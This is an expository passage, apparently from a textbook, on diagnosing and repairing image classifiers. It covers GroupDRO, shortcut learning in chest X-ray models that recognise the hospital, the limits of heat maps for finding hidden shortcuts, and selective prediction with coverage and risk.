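The right repair depends on why the classifier fails on the group. If the group is rare in the training data, the developer can collect more examples of it, which was the most popular choice among the practitioners in the study by Singla and colleagues. If the classifier relies on a shortcut, the new images should break the link between the shortcut and the class, for instance by showing monasteries without greenery around them. If the classifier relies too heavily on one genuine feature, Singla and colleagues suggest masking that feature in some of the training images, so that the network has to recognise a purse without its buckle. If the labels are wrong, the developer needs to correct them, because more data with the same labelling mistakes would reinforce the error.

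A developer who cannot collect new images can make the existing ones count for more. Ordinary training minimises the average error, to which a rare group contributes very little. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO, instead minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim g}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the settings of the network $f_\theta$, $g$ runs over the groups, and $\ell$ measures the error on an image $x$ with label $y$. The developer has to know the groups, and slice discovery can supply them.

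Zhang and colleagues used an adapted version to repair a detector that missed bicycles partly hidden by a person. They scored each training image for this condition and gave more weight to those that fitted it. The detector's average precision on bicycles, a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects without false positives, rose from 27.2 to 33.6. Further training on all bicycle images without the extra weight raised it only to 28.6, so targeting the partly hidden bicycles added about five points. The published comparison covers only bicycles, so it doesn't show whether the detector became worse at finding motorcycles or pedestrians.

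Another option is to retrain only the network's last layer on a mixture of images that fit the discovered slices and images that don't. Zhang and colleagues did this with slices from three methods and measured accuracy on the worst group. On Waterbirds the choice of method made no clear difference. Accuracy was 90.4% with GH-ESD's slices, 89.8% with Domino's and 88.9% with those of a method called FACTS, and these differences are within the variation between runs. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair, the quality of the slices evidently did affect the repair. Accuracy was 88.2% with GH-ESD's slices, 82.7% with Domino's and 60.0% with those from FACTS.

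Worst-group accuracy can also reveal some side effects of a repair. If the repair shifts errors from one labelled group to another, the second group becomes the worst and its accuracy becomes the score. The score does not cover groups without labels. Johnson and colleagues warn that a repair based on a false hypothesis may waste effort on a group that was never a problem and make the classifier worse on others.

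Overall accuracy can hide such damage. In the imaginary system from the previous section, one image in ten is a night image, so a repair that raises accuracy at night from 59% to 80% adds 2.1 points to overall accuracy. A drop from 99% to 96.7% on ordinary images would cancel that gain. Overall accuracy would stay at 95%, but errors on ordinary images would more than triple, and users who had learned to trust the system by day would now rely on it too much.

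A developer needs a separate test set for every group that matters, including groups that earlier repairs fixed, and has to test the classifier on all of them before releasing a new version. The sets also have to be large. If the classifier is right on 80% of a group, accuracy measured on 100 test images has a standard error of four percentage points, so a real drop of three or four points can easily go unnoticed. With 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.3 points.

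## Chest X-ray classifiers that learned to recognise the hospital

A large test set that covers every group the developer knows of can still fail to reveal a shortcut if its images come from the same hospitals as the training images. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, then tested them on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Researchers call this external validation. Zech and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had done it for neural networks in radiology.

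### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The 158,323 X-rays came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network in Indiana. The labels came from radiologists' written reports, read by software for NIH and Mount Sinai and by people for Indiana. By these labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

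Zech and colleagues trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

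| Training images | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai networks each did worse at the other's hospital than at their own. They also scored slightly lower in Indiana, but only 39 images there had pneumonia, so those differences could be due to chance. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on its own pooled test set and 0.815 in Indiana, a drop too large to be explained by chance.

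The network scored 0.931 on the pooled test set but only 0.733 at NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai, so the pooled score overstates the performance that doctors at either hospital would have seen. The pooled set includes comparisons between a Mount Sinai patient and an NIH patient, and a network that can tell the hospitals apart will usually get these right by ranking the Mount Sinai patient higher.

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from. It was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 737 of 771 Indiana images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, because the token looks different at each hospital. But the network could also identify the hospital from other parts of the image. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into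 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Ranking the pooled images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. None of the three pneumonia networks reached that AUC at any single hospital.

### Why the hospital predicts the disease

Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 X-rays. A treats many very sick patients, and 360 of its images show pneumonia. B sees mostly outpatients, and 40 of its images do. A network that knows nothing about lungs or hospitals does best by giving every image a score of 0.20, the overall rate. Its Brier score, the mean squared error introduced earlier, is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. If the network learns to recognise the hospital, it can give A's images 0.36 and B's images 0.04, and the error falls to

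$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.36 \times 0.64) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.04 \times 0.96) = 0.134$$

Training adjusts the network's settings to reduce its error, and a metal token marking the hospital is easier to learn to recognise than a faint shadow on a lung. If both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 20%, recognising the hospital would not reduce the error.

This network looks useful on a pooled test. Of the 400 images with pneumonia, 90% come from A, and of the 1,600 without it, 60% come from B. A random pair of one image with pneumonia and one without therefore has a $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$ chance of being ranked correctly and a 0.42 chance of a tie. Ties count half, so the AUC is $0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75$. Within either hospital, every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5. The scores are also perfectly calibrated, since 36% of the images with a score of 0.36 show pneumonia.

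Real networks combine the hospital with what they see in the lungs. Say a certain shadow is three times as common in images with pneumonia as in images without it. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of pneumonia by three, from whatever they were before:

$$\text{A: } \frac{0.36}{0.64} \times 3 = 1.69 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \frac{0.04}{0.96} \times 3 = 0.125$$

These odds correspond to probabilities of 63% and 11% for the same shadow. Both are correct, and a good doctor would also consider how common pneumonia is on her ward. But at hospital C, which has B's pneumonia rate and a scanner whose images look like A's, the network outputs 63% for patients whose true probability is 11%. At a hospital with A's patients and B's scanner, it would underestimate the probability and miss cases.

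Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the disease rates at the two hospitals. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and trained a network on each set.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on both hospitals pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
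| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did better on the pooled images when the hospitals' pneumonia rates differed more, which is strong evidence that it was using the hospital to make its predictions. The decline in Indiana also fits this explanation, but the estimates are rough because they rest on 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval is 0.552 to 0.730 for the top row and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced row.

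Training and using a network at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Among Mount Sinai's portable X-rays, a network distinguished images taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different makers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

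### COVID-19 classifiers built from two collections

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups trained classifiers on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. The disease rates at the two sources were therefore 100% and 0%, so a classifier could get a perfect score just by recognising the source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built networks in the same way to find out what the networks had learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021).

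DeGrave and colleagues took their 408 positive X-rays from an online collection, gathered from scientific publications and websites, and their negative ones from the NIH X-rays. For the external test, they used 1,596 positive images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain and 96,270 negative ones from PadChest, a collection from a single hospital in the same region. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. The researchers had expected networks trained on the Spanish images to do better, because the positive and negative images came from one region, but these networks also did well on their own test images and badly on those from the other dataset.

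The gap could have come from differences in the positive cases rather than from a shortcut. Publications tend to print X-rays with clear signs of disease, while the Spanish collection counted anyone with a positive laboratory test, including patients whose lungs looked normal. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation, counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained. It also remained with simpler networks.

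They then looked for the features responsible. Heat maps, whose reliability is a separate question, often highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers, printed arrows and image edges. A second kind of network, trained to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative, changed the markers and borders as well as the cloudiness of the lungs.

To measure the effect of the markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had a larger effect than the markers on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one. In another image, moving the shoulders up to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the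 positive collection, multiplied the predicted odds by about 700.

### What the tests can establish

External validation measures how well a classifier works at another hospital, but doesn't explain why its accuracy differs there. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were bedside scans of inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's labelling software also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility. Even a network that looked only at lungs could lose accuracy because of such differences.

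A good result at an outside hospital doesn't rule out a shortcut either, since the same shortcut may work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) about as well in new hospitals as in the ones they were trained on. If sicker patients everywhere are more likely to be X-rayed in one direction, a classifier can pass an external test by recognising that direction.

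A classifier can find many collapsed lungs by finding chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat them. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. Such a classifier may work at any hospital where most patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain, but miss untreated patients in the emergency department. Scoring images with and without the suspected feature separately can reveal this problem, provided someone has recorded which images contain the feature.

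The hospital is a nuisance variable, a property of the image that should not by itself decide the diagnosis. If well-trained networks cannot predict the hospital from the image, it is unlikely to serve as a shortcut, but on chest X-rays they nearly always can. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to tell four large public collections apart. The best was right 99% of the time even when everything but the heart and lungs was blacked out. Shuffling patches of the images barely lowered accuracy, but shuffling every pixel lowered it to 58%, still more than twice the 25% expected from guessing. Most of the information that identifies the collection is therefore in the fine texture, and some is in the brightness of the pixels alone, so cropping out the metal tokens would not remove it.

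*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a classifier may carry information about the hospital without using it for the diagnosis. The review describes an experiment that filtered this information out of the embeddings of UNI, a large pretrained network for tissue slides. The AUC for naming the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Most of the disease performance evidently did not depend on the filtered information. The small loss could mean that the filter removed a shortcut, or that it removed genuine medical information, because hospitals also differ in how severe their patients' disease is.

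Altering a suspected feature gives the most direct evidence that a classifier uses it, if a control rules out that any edit of that size would have the same effect. But this tests only features that someone already suspects, and a huge change in the classifier's output for one pair of images doesn't show how many diagnoses depend on the marker. To find that out, a developer would have to swap or mask the markers throughout a test set and measure the accuracy again. Retraining with equal disease rates across hospitals, as Zech and colleagues did, doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular feature, but it does require access to the training data.

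### Shortcuts in current medical models

Networks still lose much of their accuracy when they are used at a different hospital. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of four public collections and tested them on the other three. A DenseNet-161 trained on NIH images had an average AUC over six labels of 0.921 at NIH, 0.723 on PadChest, 0.652 on images from a Boston hospital and 0.516, close to chance, on images from Stanford.

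The results were also erratic. When two similar networks trained on the Stanford images were tested on PadChest instead of Stanford, one's score rose from 0.816 to 0.880 and the other's fell from 0.828 to 0.590. Each result came from a single training run, and the collections had different labelling methods, so shortcuts are probably only part of the explanation. Two radiologists who checked a sample of the labels disagreed with many of them.

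Large pretrained models, often called foundation models, have seen images from more hospitals. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran a feature-alteration test on two of them, ELIXR-B and Ark+. They used an image generator to add one disease at a time to real X-rays with no abnormal findings, then measured how the scores for other diseases changed. ELIXR-B's scores for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs rose most, by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other disease by 20 to 58 points. The models were using signs of one disease as a shortcut for predicting others.

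Some of the increase may be correct. Radiologists who checked the edited images saw an enlarged heart that the edit was not meant to add in 35% to 50% of images for most of the added diseases. That would not explain why adding fluid to the lungs changed the score for a hernia. Cooke and colleagues also trained a classifier on both real and edited NIH images. It was more accurate on five of six diseases in outside collections than a similar classifier trained only on real NIH images. But it tended to score a disease too low when another was present, probably because each edit had added only one disease.

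Evidence that pretrained models use drains as a shortcut is weaker. Pedersen and colleagues examined MedCLIP, a medical relative of CLIP, by training simple classifiers on the outputs of its successive layers. For collapsed lungs, the final classifier had an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without, a much smaller gap than in the older network. Its confidence rose in the late layers, where earlier experiments had found that small, local shortcuts appear. But they inspected five images labelled as having no drain, and three contained one. The simple classifiers could also have learned the shortcut from their own training images, in which case MedCLIP only made drains easy to detect.

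General-purpose models can learn similar shortcuts without being trained on a hospital's labels. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested such a model on separating normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the concepts the model relied on most was "wiring", which covered pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. Patients have these because a doctor already thought they were ill.

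None of these experiments tested a commercial chest X-ray product, so they can't show how common the fault is in software that hospitals buy. Developers don't always look for it. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* (2026) presents a new classifier for COVID-19 and other viral pneumonia, tested at one outside hospital. Its developers acknowledge they did not try masking the markers or borders, the features DeGrave and colleagues had identified more than five years earlier.

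### Testing a product at the hospital that will use it

A hospital usually cannot retrain a product or inspect its training images, but it can test the product on its own patients. Five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand jointly advise hospitals to measure a product's accuracy on the intended patients before introducing it, and then to keep monitoring it in case the accuracy drifts (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*).

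A local test needs many X-rays when the disease is rare. Indiana's set of 3,807 X-rays was large for a local test, but it included only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the pooled network's AUC ran from 0.745 to 0.885. If 1% of X-rays show the disease, a hospital needs about 20,000 consecutive X-rays to get 200 cases. It can save work by collecting known cases from its archive and adding a random sample of other patients. It then has to recalculate the share of alerts that are correct using the real disease rate, because the test set has a much higher proportion of sick patients than the hospital normally sees.

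The hospital also needs to test the threshold it will use, because the AUC does not measure performance at any particular threshold. Rafferty and Rajan kept the thresholds they had chosen on the training hospital's images, and at new hospitals most of the networks caught nearly all the disease but also flagged most of the healthy patients. Even a threshold chosen locally may not make a product usable. When Zech and colleagues set one that caught 38 of Indiana's 39 pneumonia cases, their pooled network also flagged 77% of the other patients, and only 1.3% of its alerts were correct.

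Mount Sinai's two departments are a reason to report results separately for each department and scanner. A new scanner calls for another test, as does a software update that replaces the product's pretrained model. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) compared 18 public models by checking which X-rays each one places closest to a given X-ray. On average, two models had fewer than one of the ten nearest X-rays in common. They suggest that users run this comparison, which needs no labels, on their own images before accepting a replacement model. It can show that the new model represents a hospital's patients differently, but the hospital still needs labelled X-rays to find out whether the diagnoses have become better or worse.

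## Testing whether heat maps reveal a hidden shortcut

A developer who already suspects that a classifier relies on the markers on an X-ray can test this by swapping them. Developers hoped that heat maps would help them find shortcuts they didn't already suspect. A heat map colours the parts of an image that are said to have influenced the output. If a classifier relied on a hospital's marker, the marker would be highlighted, and anyone who looked through a few dozen maps could notice it without extra labels or a list of possible shortcuts.

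The simplest heat map uses the gradient, the rate at which a class's score changes as each pixel gets brighter or darker. If $S_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$ for image $x$, the value of pixel $i$ on the map is

$$M_i(x) = \left| \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the values for all pixels in one backward pass through the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the gradient of a linear classifier is its weights. If the score is $3x_1 + 0.5x_2$, the map shows 3 and 0.5, which fully describe how the score depends on the inputs. A deep network's gradient differs from image to image and describes only the effect of small changes to that image.

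Plain gradient maps look speckled, so researchers have developed several variants. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which gives crisp outlines. Grad-CAM computes the gradient at a late layer, which gives a coarse but smooth map.

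### The horse classifier that relied on a source tag

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The classifier was an older type, not a neural network, but it recognised horses about as well as one. They made the heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which gives each pixel a share of the classifier's score so that the shares add up to the score.

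The classifier's heat maps for some horse pictures were brightest in the lower left corner, where a line of text named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse pictures, the classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply. They also pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, and the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Heat maps for a separate neural network highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected that network's output.

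Here a heat map exposed a shortcut that nobody had suspected, and the edited pictures confirmed it. But a single success cannot show how often people look at heat maps and miss a shortcut. To measure that, an experimenter needs classifiers with known faults.

### Whether the maps depend on the classifier

The 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, until nothing it had learned was left. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as an explanation of the network should. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no classifier.

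*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the result of the sanity check depends on the task. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed on redesigned tasks in which each image contained several objects but only one determined the label. The check may therefore be too weak to rank methods, and passing it is at most a minimum requirement.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) examined which faults heat maps expose. They trained a network on birds pasted onto sky and dogs pasted onto bamboo forest, and the maps correctly highlighted the backgrounds the network relied on. The maps were little help in finding wrong labels, because a training image got nearly the same map whether its label was right or wrong. In a study with 54 people, participants rejected faulty networks mainly because the predicted dog breeds were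 wrong, and paid little attention to the maps. They were unsure about the network that relied on the background.

### Planting a shortcut and hiding it from the tester

In the bird-and-dog test, the experimenters knew to compare the maps with the background. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) removed this advantage in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They describe an engineer who receives a network for diagnosing knee arthritis without knowing that it relies on a hospital tag, and they ask whether she could discover this from explanations of the network's outputs.

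They trained networks to judge bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise ten breeds of dog. In each case, they added one of three features to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. For the hand X-rays, the class was children before puberty. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the feature to images that the network had placed in other classes and measured how often the answer switched to the planted class $j$:

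$$\text{spurious score} = \mathbb{P}\big(\hat{Y}(x \text{ with feature}) = j \;\big|\; \hat{Y}(x) \neq j\big)$$

A network counted as relying on the shortcut if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if the score was below 0.1 for every class and all three features.

They tested three kinds of explanation:

- **Heat maps** came from plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.
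- **Concept activation** measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the tester chooses. In the version they used, TCAV, the tester collects images that show the concept, such as a tag or a wrist. A simple classifier then finds the direction $v$ in the network's internal activations $h$ that separates these images from others. The class depends on the concept to the extent that its score rises along that direction, which is $\nabla_h S_c(h) \cdot v$.
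- **Training point ranking** lists the training images that most affect the network's error on a chosen test image. If the network relies on a tag, a test image with a tag should bring up training images with tags.

Adebayo and colleagues measured the visual similarity between heat maps on a scale where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives three of their comparisons for the hand X-rays.

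| Comparison | Tag: gradient | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: gradient | Blur: guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut: map of an image with the feature, against an ideal map that marks only the feature | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Unknown shortcut: maps from the faulty and the normal network, for images without the feature | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| False alarm: maps from the faulty and the normal network, for images with the feature | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

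A high number in the first row is good. A tester who suspects the tag, and so checks the map of an image that contains one, will see the tag highlighted. The tester would learn little about the blur, which covers a wide area and has no outline.

In the second row, a high number is bad, because the faulty network's maps then look like a normal network's. A simplified network shows why an image without the tag gives nothing away. Suppose the score for "before puberty" is

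$$b + 3\max(0,\, t - 0.5)$$

where $b$ is the evidence from the bones and $t$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how much the corner looks like the tag. Deep networks contain many steps of this "max" type. With the tag present, $t = 1$, and the score changes three times as fast with $t$ as with $b$, so the corner dominates the map. Without it, $t = 0$, and a small change in $t$ has no effect, so the map shows only bones.

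The value of 0.37 for plain gradients is hard to interpret. It counts as weak similarity, so the faulty network's maps did differ from the normal network's, and Adebayo and colleagues perhaps read too much into it when they conclude that the maps give no warning. In practice, though, an engineer with one network has no normal version to compare it with, and she wouldn't know from a slightly unusual map to look for a tag.

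False alarms are a more serious problem. On dog photographs with a tag, the plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for similarity to the ideal "tag only" map when the network relied on the tag, and 0.76 when it did not. A tag has sharp edges and high contrast, which plausibly make it look bright on the map in either case. A bright tag is therefore a reason to test further, but it does not prove that the network uses a shortcut.

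TCAV found the tag and the stripes when the tester included them among the concepts, but not the blur. It also raised fewer false alarms. When the tester checked only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, the results for faulty and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable. Training point ranking had the same limitation, because it brought up tagged training images only if the tester chose a tagged test image. Adebayo and colleagues also tried a method that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

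### What people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and gave the other group no warning. Participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV results, training point rankings or, in the control condition, only the classifier's predictions. The table shows the median ratings.

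| Explanation | Normal classifier, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rated the faulty classifier below the middle of the scale. Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject it. The faulty classifier's median rating was 3 with each explanation and 4 without one, but a developer who feels neutral about a classifier that depends on a planted tag may well release it. A quarter of the participants had no familiarity with machine learning, so experienced developers might do better. How explanations affect the trust of ordinary users is a separate question.

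### Comparing many heat maps at once

Defenders of heat maps reply that people should not have to judge them one at a time. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that shortcuts often change position and may appear in only a few images, so someone looking at a sample can easily miss them.

Lapuschkin and colleagues had already grouped similar heat maps automatically. For the horse classifier, the grouping separated pictures it recognised by horse and rider, by hurdles and other riding equipment, and by source tags. For the neural network, grouping revealed a shortcut they had missed when inspecting the maps of all 20 classes by hand. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make pictures square, which for aeroplanes was usually plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. This is good evidence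 that grouping can find an unknown shortcut, although nobody knows how many others it missed.

A later method, OSCAR, can test for shortcuts based on features that people cannot see. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs on X-rays in which the presence of fluid was almost perfectly correlated with the patient's sex. They divided the images into regions and ranked the regions by their average heat. Then they compared this ranking with that of a network trained to recognise sex, after subtracting what both had in common with a network trained on balanced data. The remaining correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and how they divided the images. It fell towards zero as they balanced the training data, as it should if it measures the shortcut. OSCAR is a strong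 test for a known shortcut but does not search for unknown ones, because the tester has to choose the suspected feature, in this case sex, and have it on record for every patient.

Heat maps, like slice discovery, can only reveal features present in the developer's images. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted trojans in networks, so that a trigger such as a fork caused a particular wrong answer. Even on images that contained a trigger, most of the 16 heat map methods they tested did not reliably mark it better than an edge detector. They recommend methods that generate images from scratch to provoke a given answer, which can reveal triggers missing from the test data.

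### Searching through concepts and internal features

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that came closer to testing an unknown feature. It used a network with four secret triggers, each an everyday object. Two of the five entries identified all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One of these entries used a method that generates images. The other used TextCAVs, a method related to TCAV that uses CLIP to turn words into directions in the network's activations, so users can test a long list of concepts without collecting pictures of each.

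This result answers part of the 2022 criticism, because a long enough list can include a shortcut that nobody suspected. But the contestants had advantages that the engineer with the knee classifier lacks. They knew that the network had four faults, that each trigger was an object, and which wrong answer each trigger produced. TextCAVs also found the suspicious words by comparing the network with an ordinary one that had no triggers. Casper and colleagues add that triggers based on a visual style, such as a wood-grain texture, remained hard to find.

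Newer tools start from the network's own features instead of a list of concepts to test. SemanticLens collects the image patches that most strongly activate each neuron and uses a model such as CLIP to label them. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses these labels to sort neurons into valid, spurious and unexpected ones. The "unexpected" group is the main advance over TCAV, which tests only the concepts users list, but someone still has to decide what the neurons in it mean and whether they matter.

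Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to automate that decision. They break a network's computations into thousands of features and measure how strongly each one influences the feature for a class. If a feature strongly influences it but rarely appears with the class in a broad mixture of photographs, they label that feature a shortcut. In a network trained on ImageNet, this method labeled graffiti a shortcut for freight cars and bird feeders a shortcut for hummingbirds.

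Both shortcuts were already known from earlier work, and two examples are too few to estimate how often the rule misses shortcuts or raises false alarms. Searching thousands of features produces chance findings, just as testing thousands of slices does, and *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the same warning for language models. The rule also needs photographs in which the shortcut is rare. If all of a developer's positive X-rays came from one hospital, that hospital's marker would appear with the disease every time, and the rule would label the marker a genuine cause.

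Another approach shows the developer an altered image instead of a map. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) generates images that change the classifier's answer, and a teacher says whether each change was relevant. Retraining on this feedback outperformed other repair methods on five datasets, without anyone naming the shortcut beforehand. Recognising an irrelevant change is easier than guessing the shortcut in advance, but the change must be visible and the teacher must know the subject.

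*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tests classifiers that read an image together with a text. It measures how much the image and the text each contributed to a prediction and flags cases that depart from the classifier's usual pattern. When a hospital marker was planted in one of the two, the method flagged every image case and 73.8% of the text cases, with no false alarms. The tester doesn't have to specify the marker, so this comes close to detecting an unknown shortcut. However, the test groups had at most 15 inputs each, and the method could miss a shortcut present in most images because it would be part of the usual pattern.

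Planted faults may also differ from natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises this doubt about similar tests on language models, and it applies to images too. A tag that decides the answer more than 85% of the time is a cruder fault than most networks acquire by accident, so the 2022 results may even overstate how well the explanations work.

### What a developer may infer from a clean heat map

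A heat map that highlights no shortcut is useful evidence when the developer suspects a particular visible feature, such as a tag. The image has to contain that feature, and the map has to be computed for the score of the class that the feature might predict. If the maps for many such images don't highlight the feature, and the method passes the randomisation checks, the classifier probably doesn't depend heavily on that feature.

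A heat map is almost no evidence against a shortcut that the developer hasn't thought of. The shortcut may be absent from the image, or spread too thinly to stand out, like the blur or fine texture that networks use to recognise which hospital an image came from. A map that highlights the lungs doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because it shows where the classifier is sensitive but not which property of that area it uses. The map would look the same whether the classifier used signs of disease or the brightness or scanner noise inside the lungs.

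A developer who wants to find unknown shortcuts should therefore group many heat maps, search a broad list of concepts, and treat any feature this reveals as a possible shortcut. The developer should then alter that feature throughout a test set. Even if the search finds nothing, the classifier still needs external validation.

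## Flagging single images that a classifier is likely to get wrong

Error slices, external validation and altered markers all require images with known labels. Once a classifier is in use, new X-rays arrive without labels, so nobody can immediately check its answers. A failure detector gives each new image $x$ a score $g(x)$. If the score is below a threshold $\tau$, the system withholds its answer and passes the image to a person.

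The simplest failure detector is the classifier's own confidence score for the class it picks. It needs no extra training or computation, and ambiguous images tend to get lower scores.

### Coverage and selective risk

Withholding answers prevents errors but creates work. Coverage is the share of images on which the system still answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{images with } g(x) \ge \tau}{\text{all images}} \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers with } g(x) \ge \tau}{\text{images with } g(x) \ge \tau}$$

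Suppose a classifier makes 50 errors on 1,000 images. The 100 images with the lowest top scores go to a person, and they include 30 of the errors. The system answers the other 900, so coverage is 90%, and the risk falls from 5% to $20/900 = 2.2\%$. Withholding a random sample of 100 images instead would remove about five errors and leave the risk at about 5%. A perfect detector would withhold only the 50 errors, reducing the risk to zero at 95% coverage.

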